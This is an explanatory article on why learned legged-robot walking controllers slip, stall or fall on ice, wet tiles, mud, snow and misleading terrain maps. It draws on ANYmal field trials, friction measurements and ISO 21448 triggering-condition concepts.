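# How terrain and surface changes make learned legged-robot controllers slip, stall or fall

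## How learned controllers walk, and what counts as a triggering condition

Legged robots move on jointed, motor-driven legs instead of wheels or tracks, which lets them climb stairs and step over obstacles. Quadrupeds, which have four legs, are used commercially mostly for inspection, at places such as offshore gas platforms, mines and power plants. A locomotion controller is the software that makes a legged robot walk. For decades engineers wrote model-based controllers, which compute motion from explicit equations of the robot and its contacts with the ground. Many of today's controllers are learned instead. Engineers train a neural network to walk in a computer simulation, then copy it onto the real robot. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, report that developers now train most low-level walking software this way.

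Learned controllers have carried robots over mud, snow and rubble that defeated earlier designs. They also slip, get stuck and fall, often while every motor, sensor and program is working as built, because the ground has some property that the design did not cover. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), calls such a circumstance a triggering condition. Which properties of the ground count as triggering conditions depends on how a learned controller works and on what keeps a foot in place.

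### The control loop

Walking starts with a command from a person with a remote control or from a navigation program. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for ANYmal, a quadruped from the Swiss company ANYbotics. The command gives a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn. Fifty times a second, the policy, the trained neural network at the centre of the controller, takes in the command and the latest sensor readings and adjusts a built-in stepping motion to set a target angle for each of the robot's twelve joints. Motor controllers turn these targets into torque, running at roughly 200 to 1,000 cycles a second according to Frey and colleagues. The foot pushes on the ground, the ground pushes back, the body moves, and the policy receives the result in the next sensor readings.

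The targets are positions, not forces, and this matters for slipping. The torque at a joint follows, approximately,

τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d q̇,

where q* is the target angle, q the measured angle, q̇ its rate of change, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The leg behaves much like a damped spring stretched towards its target. On ground that grips, the pull of the spring becomes a push on the body. On slippery ground the foot slides towards its target, and the body receives less push than the same target would give on dry concrete.

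The readings come from two kinds of sensor. Proprioceptive sensors measure the robot's own body, with encoders for joint angles and an inertial measurement unit for rotation and acceleration. Exteroceptive sensors measure the surroundings, and include cameras, depth sensors and lidar, which measures distance by laser. A blind controller uses only proprioception. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for ANYmal and acknowledges that the robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. A perceptive controller, such as the one from Miki and colleagues, adds exteroception and can lift a foot before it reaches a step. Neither kind of controller measures friction in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that cameras and lidar cannot reliably measure friction or softness, and proprioceptive sensors detect a slippery patch only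 after a foot has landed on it.

Perceptive controllers often use a simplified map of the terrain. Miki and colleagues convert lidar or depth-camera readings into an elevation map, a grid around the robot that stores one ground height per cell. Mapping software updates the grid 20 times a second, using an estimate of the robot's position to place new measurements. The policy then reads 52 heights around each foot, on circles with radii of 8 to 48 cm. A grid with one height per cell cannot represent an overhanging branch or distinguish the top of the snow from the soil beneath it. The map is also always slightly out of date, because the robot covers 6 cm between updates at 1.2 m/s, the speed the controller reached on flat ground. Slipping feet can corrupt the map by causing errors in the position estimate.

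### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. A simulated robot acts, a formula called the reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm shifts the network's parameters towards actions that scored better. Miki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated ANYmals at once, each for 250 time steps per round, which at 50 steps a second comes to about 83 minutes of walking per round. Keeping to the commanded velocity raised the score; foot slip, high joint torque and unwanted body rotation lowered it. (Their policy, like that of Lee and colleagues, learned by imitating a first network that had perfect knowledge of the terrain.) The quantity that the training maximises is

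E[Σ γᵗ r_t],

the expected sum of the rewards r_t, with a discount γ of 0.996 per step, so that a reward five seconds ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The E has a consequence for safety. It stands for an average over everything the simulator produces, and a condition that comes up once in ten thousand episodes barely moves that average, however badly the robot falls.

A simulator never matches the real robot exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the mismatch. Miki and colleagues found that their policy exploited simulated stair risers that were not quite vertical, and it did poorly on real stairs. Domain randomization guards against this by varying physical quantities during training, so that the policy has to work across a range of them. Miki and colleagues varied the masses of the body and legs, the starting posture and speed, and the pushes on the body, and occasionally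 set the friction of the feet low enough to make them slip. The drawback, according to Frey and colleagues, is that the policy settles on an average solution that isn't tailored to any particular robot or ground. Randomization also covers only what the simulator contains, and they list deformable terrain and feet tangled in vegetation among the situations that current simulators can't yet reproduce. A policy can still handle ground that was missing from its training. Lee and colleagues trained on rigid ground alone, and their robots walked through mud and snow. Conditions left out of training are therefore only possible causes of failure until someone tests them on real ground.

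### When a foot holds

A foot on firm ground presses into the surface and pushes along it. It holds while

F_t / F_n ≤ μ,

where F_t is the sideways force, F_n the force pressing the foot into the surface, and μ the friction coefficient, which belongs to the pairing of foot and ground. Past that limit the foot slides. Kolvenbach, Arm and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing Steep and Granular Martian Analog Slopes With a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot*, wrote this inequality directly into the model-based controller of their robot SpaceBok, so that the computer considered only foot forces inside the limit. The learned policies described above have no such line in them. Any allowance they make for friction comes from responses that training shaped.

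Standing on a slope uses part of the available friction before the robot takes a step. On a slope of angle θ, a robot of weight mg presses into the surface with a force of mg cos θ, while gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of mg sin θ. The ratio of the second force to the first is tan θ, so standing still requires a coefficient of friction μ of at least tan θ, whatever the robot weighs. Miki and colleagues took ANYmal up a Swiss mountain path with inclines of up to 38%. A 38% incline rises 0.38 m for each metre of horizontal distance, so tan θ is 0.38 and θ is 20.8°. The feet of a 50 kg robot standing there would together press into the slope with about 459 N and resist about 174 N along it. ANYmal climbed the path without falling, so the rocky, wet ground must have had a coefficient of about 0.38 or more on the steepest stretches.

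Wet ice provides far less grip. In *Evaluation of Winter Footwear*, Roshan Fekr, Li and colleagues (2021) tested ten models of winter boot, both with a friction-measuring machine and by tilting an icy floor until the people wearing the boots slipped. On wet ice, the eight ordinary models had mean coefficients of friction between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the boot and the method, which correspond to slopes of 1.7° and 5.1°. The best model, with glass fibres in its sole that dig into the ice, reached 0.26. None of the ten would hold on a 38% incline of wet ice, which requires a coefficient of 0.38. A robot's rubber foot may grip somewhat better than an ordinary boot sole, but it would need more than four times as much grip to hold on that incline.

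A robot also needs friction to change speed on level ground. To speed up or brake a robot of mass m at a rate a, the feet must together supply a horizontal force ma while supporting the weight mg, so the coefficient of friction must be at least a/g. Stopping from 1 m/s in half a second means braking at 2 m/s², which requires a coefficient of about 0.20 even if each foot's share of the horizontal force matches its share of the weight.

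They seldom do, so a slope can satisfy the tangent rule and still make a robot fall. In *Walking on Roofs*, Dettmar and Roennau (2026) put a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped, on a tilting rig covered with German roof tiles. They dragged one of its rubber feet over the flat part of a tile and measured a friction coefficient of 1.14, enough in theory for a slope of about 49°. The robot kept standing only up to 27.6° on average. When walking, it fell frequently at 25°, where the tangent rule requires a coefficient of only 0.47. This was partly because the load shifts to the hind legs on a slope, leaving the front feet with little pressing force and hence little friction. A front foot slipped before every loss of balance in the standing tests. The controller also pushed off as it would on flat ground, and the brief peaks of sideways force exceeded the friction limit. Even with the rig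 level, feet slipped off the raised edges between rows of tiles. The friction condition applies to each foot at each instant, so one foot can slip even when the average over all four is well within the limit. Dettmar and Roennau tested the manufacturer's standard walking mode as supplied, so their result is more relevant to contact mechanics than to learned policies.

Sand, mud and snow give way under a foot, which sinks until the ground beneath it can carry the load. The depth, called sinkage, grows with pressure, so the small round feet of most quadrupeds sink deep. In tests on soil that imitates Martian ground, Kolvenbach and colleagues found that flat feet of 110 cm² kept sinkage acceptable even where the soil collapsed easily. A foot can also slide because the soil beneath it fails. As a slope nears the soil's angle of internal friction, roughly the steepest angle at which loose grains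 support one another, layers of grains shear over each other and carry the foot along. Stickier rubber doesn't prevent this, but blades under the foot raised traction by 22% to 66%. Small feet that had sunk deep slid less, but they made the robot prone to tripping because the sand around them could also stop them from lifting. The point of contact also shifts within the soil, so the controller has no clear moment of touchdown to work from.

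### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, while a companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults. ANYmal's loss of a shoe on its mountain hike was a fault, whereas an undamaged foot sliding on a wet root is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 describes.

ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction" that contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. The condition activates a functional insufficiency. The standard recognises two kinds, insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A robot has the first if, for example, nobody specified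 how slippery a floor it must cope with, and the second if its cameras cannot measure friction. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the insufficiency. Both are needed, so ice is a triggering condition only for a robot whose feet or controller cannot manage it. Until someone has established that the robot cannot, the standard's term for the ice is "potential triggering condition".

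The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous ones, area 3 unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. Mud was an area 4 scenario for the blind ANYmal controller until its developers walked the robot through some. Area 3 is the hardest to handle because developers can't guard against scenarios they don't know about, and finding them takes deliberate search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts for a simulated navigation system and flags an area 3 scenario whenever a layout makes the system break its safety limits. The flagged scenario is then known, so it moves to area 2.

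Developers can redesign the system to deal with a known hazard or exclude the hazard from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a legged robot, those conditions have to cover slope and surface together, because whether a foot slips depends on both. Unitree advertises slopes of up to 40° for the Go2, but that figure is incomplete without a surface.

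Suppose a robot is crossing a tiled platform at 1 m/s where someone has spilled water, and a worker is standing close by. The water is the triggering condition. *What Makes a Floor Slippery?*, a laboratory comparison of ceramic tiles, reports that a rubber slider's coefficient of friction fell from 0.95 dry to 0.15 wet on one series of tiles but stayed at 0.58 on another. Even if a camera could detect the water, that would not be enough to determine how slippery the floor was.

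The functional insufficiency is that the robot cannot measure friction before contact. The elevation map correctly shows a flat platform, and the policy issues the same joint targets as on dry tile. If the operator then orders a stop, stopping in half a second requires a friction coefficient of 0.20, but the tile provides only 0.15, so the feet skid forwards. The encoders and the inertial unit register the skid, and the policy can respond to it, but only after the slip has begun. A body whose centre of mass is half a metre above its feet topples roughly like an inverted pendulum, and its lean grows about 2.7-fold every √(h/g) ≈ 0.23 s, or about eleven policy steps. At the blind ANYmal controller's base stepping rate of 1.25 cycles a second, a foot that has just left the ground spends 0.4 s in the air. Unless the policy lowers that foot sooner, the correction comes too late and the robot falls.

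The fall is the hazardous behaviour. It injures someone only because the worker stands within reach, and ISO treats such surroundings as a contributing factor in the harm, not its source. A fence would protect the worker but would not remove the triggering condition. A better controller can prevent the fall itself. When ANYmal stepped onto a slippery platform in a test by Miki and colleagues, the friction estimate inside the network dropped, and the robot stepped faster and stayed upright. Low friction did not trigger hazardous behaviour for that controller on that platform.

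All this vocabulary comes from an ISO standard for series-production road vehicles, and applying it to legged robots, which have their own safety standards, is an analogy. The analogy is weakest where the standard relies on a safe way to stop. A car that cannot complete its trip can usually pull over, an example of what ISO calls a minimal risk condition. A legged robot has to balance even to stand, and lying down, the obvious alternative, also has limits. The Go2 could walk up the roof tiles at 20°, but it could lie down and get up on them only at slopes of up to 11° when facing up or down the slope, and up to 7° when standing sideways.

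### Fall, stall and shutdown

Verifying and certifying the safety of walking policies remains an open problem, as Frey and colleagues note, so most evidence about triggering conditions comes from trials and field reports. Many of these count falls, in which the robot loses its balance. A robot can also stall, staying upright but making no progress, or shut down, when its own protection forces it to stop.

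Accounts of the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest run by a US defence research agency, show the difference. Miki and colleagues report that their controller took four ANYmals through more than 1,700 m of tunnel, urban and cave courses without a fall. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), about the team that fielded those robots, describes two incidents in a preliminary run that would not appear in a count of falls. One ANYmal caught a foot in a railway track, drew too much current as it strained forwards, and shut down. Another stalled before a short flight of stairs because its navigation planner, on cautious settings, produced no path; the walking policy played no part in this stall.

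Controlled trials have the same limitation. When Miki and colleagues tested their robot on wooden steps of increasing height, it failed mainly by moving sideways to avoid the step at heights up to 30.5 cm, and it hesitated in front of steps above 32 cm. With the blind controller they used for comparison, the robot's front legs began to get stuck at 20 cm. Other measures include such failures but group different kinds of failure together. To set the difficulty of their training terrain, Lee and colleagues counted a moment as a success if the robot was moving faster than 0.2 m/s in the commanded direction, and as a failure if it was slower or the episode had ended. This works well for choosing terrain, but the score doesn't distinguish a stuck robot from a fallen one.

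One outcome can also lead to another. A stalled robot injures nobody by standing still, though it may block an escape route. If it keeps pushing against an obstacle, it can trip its own current protection, as happened on the railway track. If this shuts the robot down on stairs or a steep slope, it can fall, because the low-geared motors in many newer robots turn easily under load and the legs fold once the power is off. Recording only the fall would leave out the caught foot that led to it.

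## Mud, moss, snow and loose boards: an ANYmal controller without cameras

Before 2020, researchers had mostly kept learned walking controllers on flat laboratory floors. Model-based controllers were used outdoors, but they relied on hand-written rules that triggered a particular reflex when a foot seemed to have slipped or landed. Engineers had to tune the thresholds by hand, and the rules became unreliable in mud, snow and vegetation. In October 2020, Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Korean institute KAIST and Intel published a blind controller for ANYmal that had no such rules. Newer controllers perform better, but its trials are still instructive because the robot walked on kinds of ground that were not in its training.

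### A teacher that knows the terrain and a student that infers it

The controller takes a direction as its command, not a speed, because the feasible speed on rough ground isn't known in advance. Four generators produce the built-in stepping motion, and the policy adjusts it with 16 numbers that change each leg's stepping rate and shift each foot's target position in three dimensions. The controller then uses standard geometry to calculate joint angles from the foot targets.

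When Lee and colleagues trained a blind policy directly by reinforcement learning, it could neither walk on a slope nor get over a step. They therefore split the task between two networks, a method now called teacher-student training.

The teacher exists only in simulation. Besides the robot's own readings, it receives 71 numbers that a real robot could not measure. For each foot, they give the ground height at nine points around it, the tilt of the surface beneath it, the contact force and the friction coefficient. They also give any outside force on the body and which parts of the legs are touching something. One part of the network encodes the 71 numbers as 64, and the rest combines those 64 with the robot's state to choose an action. With this information, reinforcement learning trained the teacher to walk capably in about twelve hours on a desktop computer.

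The student receives the current body readings and a history of the last two seconds, stored as 100 snapshots of 60 numbers each, but not the 71 numbers. A single snapshot is often ambiguous. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leg can have much the same posture just before it meets flat ground, a stair edge or an irregular foothold. A sequence contains more information. For example, a foot that stops before the end of its downward stroke has met raised ground, and a foot that moves backwards faster than the body moves forwards is slipping.

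To extract such patterns the student uses a temporal convolutional network. Small filters slide along the time axis, each combining five values from the history. Later layers take values that lie further apart in time, so the final output draws on the whole two seconds. The student then learns by minimising

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

where a is the student's action, l is its 64-number code for the terrain, and the bars mark the teacher's values. The first term penalises the student for acting differently from the teacher, and the second for encoding the terrain differently. When Lee and colleagues dropped the second term, the student did about as well on slopes and under sideways pushes, but it failed more often on steps.

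During this training the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher computes the right action and code for every state the robot reaches, so the student also practices recovering from its own mistakes. After about four hours it can run on the real robot without further tuning.

The length of the history mattered most where the ground changed abruptly. In simulation, a student with only 20 milliseconds of history handled uniform slopes about as well as one with two seconds, but it often failed when the hind legs reached a step. Under a steady sideways force of 50 N, the student with the longer history strayed 35.5% less from its course.

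### The terrain curriculum

Both networks trained on simulated hills, slippery hills, steps and stairs. Terrain that is too easy teaches a policy little, and so does terrain on which the robot falls at once. Lee and colleagues therefore adjusted the difficulty as training went on. For terrain with parameters c, such as the width and height of steps, they defined the traversability Tr(c, π) as the expected share of moments at which policy π passes their 0.2 m/s speed test. They then looked for terrain with a high value of

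Td(c, π) = Pr(0.5 ≤ Tr(c, π) ≤ 0.9),

the probability that traversability lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

The search uses a particle filter. For each type of terrain, it keeps ten parameter settings and tries each in 60 simulated runs. It copies settings that often give a traversability in the desired range, and the others tend to disappear. Most of the surviving settings then shift to a neighbouring value, such as a slightly higher step. As the policy improves, terrain that used to be suitable becomes too easy and drops out. Teachers that trained on uniformly random terrain instead had much lower success rates in tests.

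The lower limit of 0.5 also removes terrain from training if the policy fails there more than half the time. On stairs, the filter rejected short, steep steps. A policy can therefore finish training with little practice on the ground most likely to make it fall. The simulated terrain was all rigid. Its friction coefficient averaged 0.7 on most terrain and 0.3 on the slippery hills, and never fell below 0.1, so the policy never practiced on anything as slippery as wet ice was for the ordinary boots in the tests by Roshan Fekr and colleagues.

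### Trials in the forest

Lee and colleagues took ANYmal along mountain trails, over snow-covered hills and loose rubble, and through creeks. They measured performance on three natural surfaces and compared it with that of the model-based controller that had been the state of the art for the robot. Their energy measure is the mechanical cost of transport,

Σ[τθ̇]⁺ / (mgv),

where τ is the torque at a joint, θ̇ the joint's speed, mg the robot's weight and v its walking speed. The sum runs over the twelve joints and includes only positive power. A lower value means less mechanical work for each metre travelled.

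| | Moss | Mud | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, learned controller (m/s) | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Speed, model-based controller (m/s) | 0.199 | 0.197 | blank |
| Cost of transport, learned controller | 0.423 | 0.692 | 1.23 |
| Cost of transport, model-based controller | 0.625 | 0.931 | blank |

On moss the learned controller was 2.3 times as fast as the model-based one and used about a third less energy per metre. On mud it was 1.7 times as fast and used about a quarter less. The model-based controller has no figures for vegetation, and thick vegetation was among the causes of its catastrophic failures.

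The model-based controller's averages for moss and mud also overstate its performance, because they cover only the stretches in which it was walking successfully. It failed often on loose branches, thick vegetation and mud, and after each failure an operator put the robot back into a more stable posture. The learned controller never failed in these trials, so its averages exclude no failures.

Lee and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor the distance covered in the forest, so it is hard to judge how rarely the controller would fail over a longer period. Ten runs without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of one in four. The same controller completed four one-hour missions in the Urban Circuit of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge without failing. In vegetation, its average speed was 0.248 m/s, only slightly above the 0.2 m/s that counted as success in training.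 Somewhat denser undergrowth might have stalled the robot without making it fall.

### Loose boards and trapped feet

Lee and colleagues scattered loose boards and other debris over an indoor floor. The boards shifted when the robot stepped on them, and its feet often slipped, but it kept its balance while walking in every direction. An elevation map would have helped little, since the robot's weight changed the ground after any camera could have measured it.

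A foot can also get trapped when the leg hits an obstacle in mid-swing and the body keeps moving. Model-based controllers often have a scripted reflex for this, triggered when a sensor or an estimate indicates contact at the foot. The learned controller developed its own reflex. In one test, a front foot hit a 16.8 cm step, which was higher than the roughly 13 cm the front feet rose on flat ground. On the next swing, the robot lifted the foot over the edge. After such collisions, the left front foot rose as high as 22.5 cm and the right one 18.5 cm. The hind feet also rose higher than usual once the front legs were on the step. The controller also reacted to a blow halfway up the shin, which would not have triggered a reflex tied to foot contact.

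Lee and colleagues trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the terrain from the student policy's internal values. When the foot struck the step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose and became less certain. Because a decoder can show only that the information is present, not that the policy uses it, they also calculated how strongly each past reading affected the commanded foot height. Joint readings from the moment of collision still had a large influence more than a second later.

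The reflex works only if a collision triggers it and the foot can come free for the next swing. Ground that holds the foot from below, such as deep mud, makes this harder.

### Why training on rigid ground was enough, and where it may not be

Lee and colleagues concluded that a simulator may not have to reproduce the full variety of the physical world. The most likely reason is that the policy responds to how the ground affects the body, and soft ground often has the same effects as rigid ground that is uneven or slippery. The decoder's output supports this. When the robot carried a 10 kg load, which it had never done in simulation, the decoder estimated a downward force on the body. In dense vegetation, it estimated a force against the direction of travel. Training had included external forces on the body, so the policy already had a suitable response to both.

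Several effects of mud fit the same explanation. A foot that sinks a few centimetres resembles one that lands in a dip. Mud's shear resistance limits the sideways force on a foot (Godon, Kruusmaa and Ristolainen, 2023, *Maneuvering on non-Newtonian fluidic terrain*), so mud that shears sideways resembles a slippery floor.

The extent of the resemblance depends on the water content. Godon (2025), in *Legged Locomotion on Soft and Wet Terrains*, pressed test feet into soil and measured how quickly the supporting force grew with depth. With water at up to 20% of the soil's mass, each millimetre of depth added roughly 6 to 8 N. If the same held for larger loads and for ANYmal's feet, a 44 kg robot trotting on two feet at a time would sink about 3 to 4 cm, within the 5 cm roughness of the simulated hills. At 40% water, each millimetre added only 0.18 N, and the robot would sink until its feet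 reached firmer ground.

Suction is the most important of the other effects that have no counterpart in rigid contact. Rigid ground can only push on a foot, so lifting the foot takes no extra force, but wet, sticky mud pulls on the foot as it rises. Godon measured a suction force about half as large as the peak force during sinking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Foot Resistive Force Model for Legged Locomotion on Muddy Terrains*, used a two-legged robot with a force sensor at the ankle and found that, for feet of fixed shape, suction nearly equalled the supporting force. The two experiments used different muds and feet, which may explain the difference. Either value is a serious load for a trotting robot, because pulling up two feet presses the other two deeper. Lee and colleagues applied random outside forces to the robot's body during training, but not to its feet.

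Unlike simulated rigid ground, mud also changes over time. A foot keeps sinking after it touches down, so the leg may not have support at first contact. When Godon stepped three times on the same spot to the same depth, the third step met 18% less resistance than the first, which matters if a hind foot lands in a front foot's print. Mud that sticks to the foot makes the leg heavier in the next swing, which even the force model by Chen and colleagues leaves out. Deep mud can also hold a foot so firmly that it cannot slide at all.

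Godon also tested a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, on a 3 m track filled with 12 cm of mud, enough to cover more than half of its lower leg. With the manufacturer's trotting controller, the robot crossed only sometimes. It got across with all of Godon's own model-based controllers, which kept three feet on the ground and lifted the fourth slowly. These controllers used up to 4.4 times less energy and, like the controller by Lee and colleagues, relied on body readings alone.

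Godon does not describe the Go1's trotting controller as learned, so the result is evidence about trotting, not about learned policies. It is still relevant to the forest trials, because the policy by Lee and colleagues can only trot, and they do not report how deep their mud was. Their success shows that training on rigid ground can be enough for some mud, so "mud" is too broad a label for a triggering condition. A better candidate is mud deep and sticky enough to hold a foot as it lifts, and no published trial shows this controller handling such mud.

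### What body readings can reveal about the ground

Work since 2025 has confirmed that a robot can learn much about terrain without cameras, and has clarified when its sensor readings are misleading. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Locomotion on Mud through Proprioceptive Sensing of Substrate Properties*, built a small robot that pulls itself along with two flippers. It used motor current and position to estimate how strongly the mud resisted penetration, sideways shear and withdrawal. When the robot always pushed its flippers 3 cm deep, it slipped in weak, watery mud and moved at only 2.1 cm/s. When it always pushed them 5 cm deep, it got stuck in stiffer, stickier mud and averaged 3.0 cm/s. When it chose the depth from its own measurements, it moved at 5.1 cm/s in the watery mud and 7.2 cm/s in the stiffer mud. Pushing deeper reduces slipping but can get the robot stuck, so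 a robot that detects only poor progress cannot tell whether to push its flippers deeper or less deep.

The experiment also showed a limit of such sensing. When the mud held firm and the robot moved forwards, the flippers registered only the force needed to drag the body along, so the robot underestimated the mud's shear strength by about half. Liu and colleagues corrected for the drag, but feet have the same underlying problem. A foot that holds shows only that the ground can bear the present load, and the robot cannot measure the limit until the ground gives way. Their robot also ran on a rail that kept it from tipping, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a robot that can fall.

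*Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025) compares two gaits of a 12 kg quadruped on sand and on an artificial crust. It notes that sensing terrain through the legs requires motors with low gearing, because friction in a large gearbox hides the forces at the foot. Foot contact also gives the height of the ground only relative to the body, so an error in the estimate of either height carries over into the other. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) estimates the two together.

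Pan and colleagues criticise teacher-student training because it adds a stage, can restrict the student to what the teacher does, and may leave the student unprepared for states the teacher never reached. The last criticism applies less to Lee and colleagues' method, in which the student generated its own training states. Pan and colleagues instead train a single blind policy in one stage. Its network keeps a running summary of past readings, and an extra branch, used only during training, learns to reconstruct the robot's state and the terrain from that summary. The policy reached a terrain difficulty 15% higher than the strongest earlier blind method in their comparison, with 44% less computation per control step. Simple decoders could recover terrain information from every layer before the output. Lee and colleagues had found similar information in their student, so the ability to infer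 terrain doesn't depend on having a teacher.

### One gait, slow probing and the cliff

Lee and colleagues list three limits of their controller. It only trots, although ANYmal can use other gaits, and the experiments in deep mud suggest that a slower gait with three feet on the ground would sometimes be safer. It will walk off a cliff if commanded to. It also walks cautiously, at around 0.4 m/s on flat ground, because it has to probe the terrain with its legs.

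Better training cannot remove this last limit. On a low step down, the foot lands later than expected, and the policy can use the delay to adjust. At a cliff edge, the body readings are the same as on level ground until the foot should have touched down, and by then the robot has already begun to shift its weight onto a leg with nothing beneath it. In ISO 21448 terms, the edge is the triggering condition, and the lack of information about the ground ahead is the functional insufficiency.

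Whoever gives the commands must keep a blind robot away from edges, or the controller needs other sensors. Adding cameras or lidar would bring back problems that the blind controller avoids, because the terrain-mapping methods of the time failed in snow, water and dense vegetation. Lee and colleagues proposed a controller that would use these sensors when they work and keep walking using only readings from the robot's own body when they fail.

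## Misleading terrain maps: an ANYmal controller with depth sensing

In January 2022, fifteen months after the blind controller appeared, its five authors and a new lead author, Takahiro Miki, published the kind of controller they had proposed. They fitted ANYmal with either two lidars or four depth cameras and trained a policy that uses an elevation map but can also walk without one. On flat ground, the new controller reached 1.2 m/s and turned at 3 radians per second, compared with 0.6 m/s and 0.6 radians per second for the blind one. Later controllers climb and jump far better, but the 2022 trials are still worth studying because they record many ways in which a terrain map can be wrong even when no sensor has broken.

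A wrong terrain map can be worse than no map. If the map shows a step, the robot lifts its feet higher and leans forward before it gets there, and if the step is not there, the robot has to recover from those adjustments. The controller therefore needs a way to rely on the map only to the extent that it matches the ground.

### The belief encoder and its gate

Training again used a teacher and a student, but this time the student also received deliberately corrupted terrain heights. It had to estimate the true terrain, along with friction and the other quantities given only to the teacher. The student stores its estimate as a list of 120 numbers called the belief state.

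At each time step, a small network compresses the 208 heights, 52 for each foot, into 96 map features, written l_t^e. The encoder then computes

b′_t, h_{t+1} = RNN(o_t^p, l_t^e, h_t)

α_t = σ(g_a(b′_t))

b_t = g_b(b′_t) + l_t^e ⊙ α_t.

The RNN is a recurrent network that carries a memory h from one step to the next. It combines this memory with the body readings o^p and the map features to form a provisional belief b′. The functions g_a and g_b are small networks, and σ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The result, α, is the gate, with one value for each map feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A map feature enters the final belief almost unchanged when its α is close to 1, and when α is close to 0 the belief depends on b′ alone. The map also feeds into b′, so an α near 0 blocks only the direct route, and the recurrent network has to learn separately to discount bad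 heights.

The student learns when to close the gate through training, without a hand-written rule. Training minimises the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions, plus half the squared error in reconstructing the true terrain and the other hidden quantities from the belief state. A gate that lets false heights through increases both errors. The student needs memory, since versions without a recurrent network failed to reconstruct the hidden quantities.

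The gate helped mostly when the map was good. On simulated stairs with small map errors, the student's actions differed from the teacher's by 0.854 on average with the gate and by 0.961 without it. With large map errors, the figures were 1.387 and 1.438. Even with the gate, going from small to large map errors increased the difference by 62% on stairs, but by only 27% on rough ground, where foot placement matters less.

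### Damaged maps in training

At the start of each simulated run and again partway through, the training software chose one of three map conditions. In 60% of cases it added only the small errors of a working map. In 30% it shifted the heights around each foot together by a large amount, as happens when the position estimate drifts or the ground gives way. In the remaining 10% it added so much noise to every height that the map was useless, as after a sensor failure. The software also divided the terrain into cells and gave each its own height offset, so the robot could walk from an area where the map was right into one where it was consistently too high or too low, as at the edge of deep snow.

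In simulation, these errors did not depend on the shape of the terrain, so the map was as likely to fail on a level floor as beside a drop. On a real robot, the ground that the sensors cannot see often lies behind an edge, which means a gap in the map can indicate a drop. The student could not learn this connection because it was absent from the simulated errors.

### Metal, snow, grass and branches

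On a reflective metal floor, the depth cameras' data showed a false trench. A stereo camera works out distance by matching the same detail in two images, assuming that light has travelled in a straight line. An object's reflection appears as far below a shiny floor as the object is above it, so the mapping software places a surface at that depth.

Snow caused two errors in the terrain map. It has little texture for a stereo camera to match, so in one deployment the cameras returned no depth and the map stayed empty. When a sensor did return a depth, it measured the top of the snow, but the robot's legs sank below that level. The legs also sank below the measured surface of grass and other soft plants.

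The map stored one height per cell, and the software took that height from whatever hung overhead, so branches and low ceilings appeared as tall obstacles. Ground behind structures was missing from the map. Because all the sensors were on the robot, they could detect little of what lay beyond the next rise when it walked uphill.

Some hazards are too flat to appear in a height map. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) laid out a box, a bottle, a phone and a water spill, all visible to a colour camera. In a map built from lidar, the box stood out, the bottle was hard to tell from noise, and the phone and the water did not appear.

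### From a slipping foot to a false map

Soft and slippery ground can also damage a map that the sensors measured correctly. The position estimate behind the map comes partly from the legs. If a foot stands still, any movement of the leg relative to the body must come from the body moving over the foot. With s as the position of the foot relative to the body and ω as the body's rate of rotation, the estimated velocity of the body is

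v_est = −(ṡ + ω × s).

If the foot slides at velocity u, the true velocity is v_est + u, so the estimate is wrong by the speed of the slip. If a foot skids backwards as it pushes, the robot appears to have travelled further forwards than it has. If a foot sinks, the body appears higher than it is, and new ground measurements enter the map too high.

If the supporting feet slide at 0.3 m/s for a fifth of a second, the robot's position estimate is off by 6 cm. On a 38% slope, shifting the map by 6 cm makes its heights wrong by about 2 cm, which hardly matters. On stairs with 17 cm risers, the same shift leaves most of each tread correct, but the heights in a 6 cm strip at every edge are wrong by the full 17 cm. In practice, readings from the inertial unit and a drift correction in the mapping software reduce the error.

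When ANYmal stepped onto the slippery platform, its feet slid and upset the position estimate, which made the map unstable while the robot was trying to keep its balance. The policy relied on body readings instead until the map settled. A policy that depended more on the map would have put the robot at greater risk, because a foot placed using a false map can slip again and add to the error.

Later comparisons support this. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) describes tests that raised the error in a quadruped's velocity estimate to as much as four times the level common in training. The success rate fell considerably more for a policy using an accumulated elevation map than for one using proximity sensors on the feet. Two-legged robots have less margin for error, and according to *Now You See That* (2026), accumulated map errors directly cause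 them to misplace their feet and fall, especially when they run, jump or use stairs.

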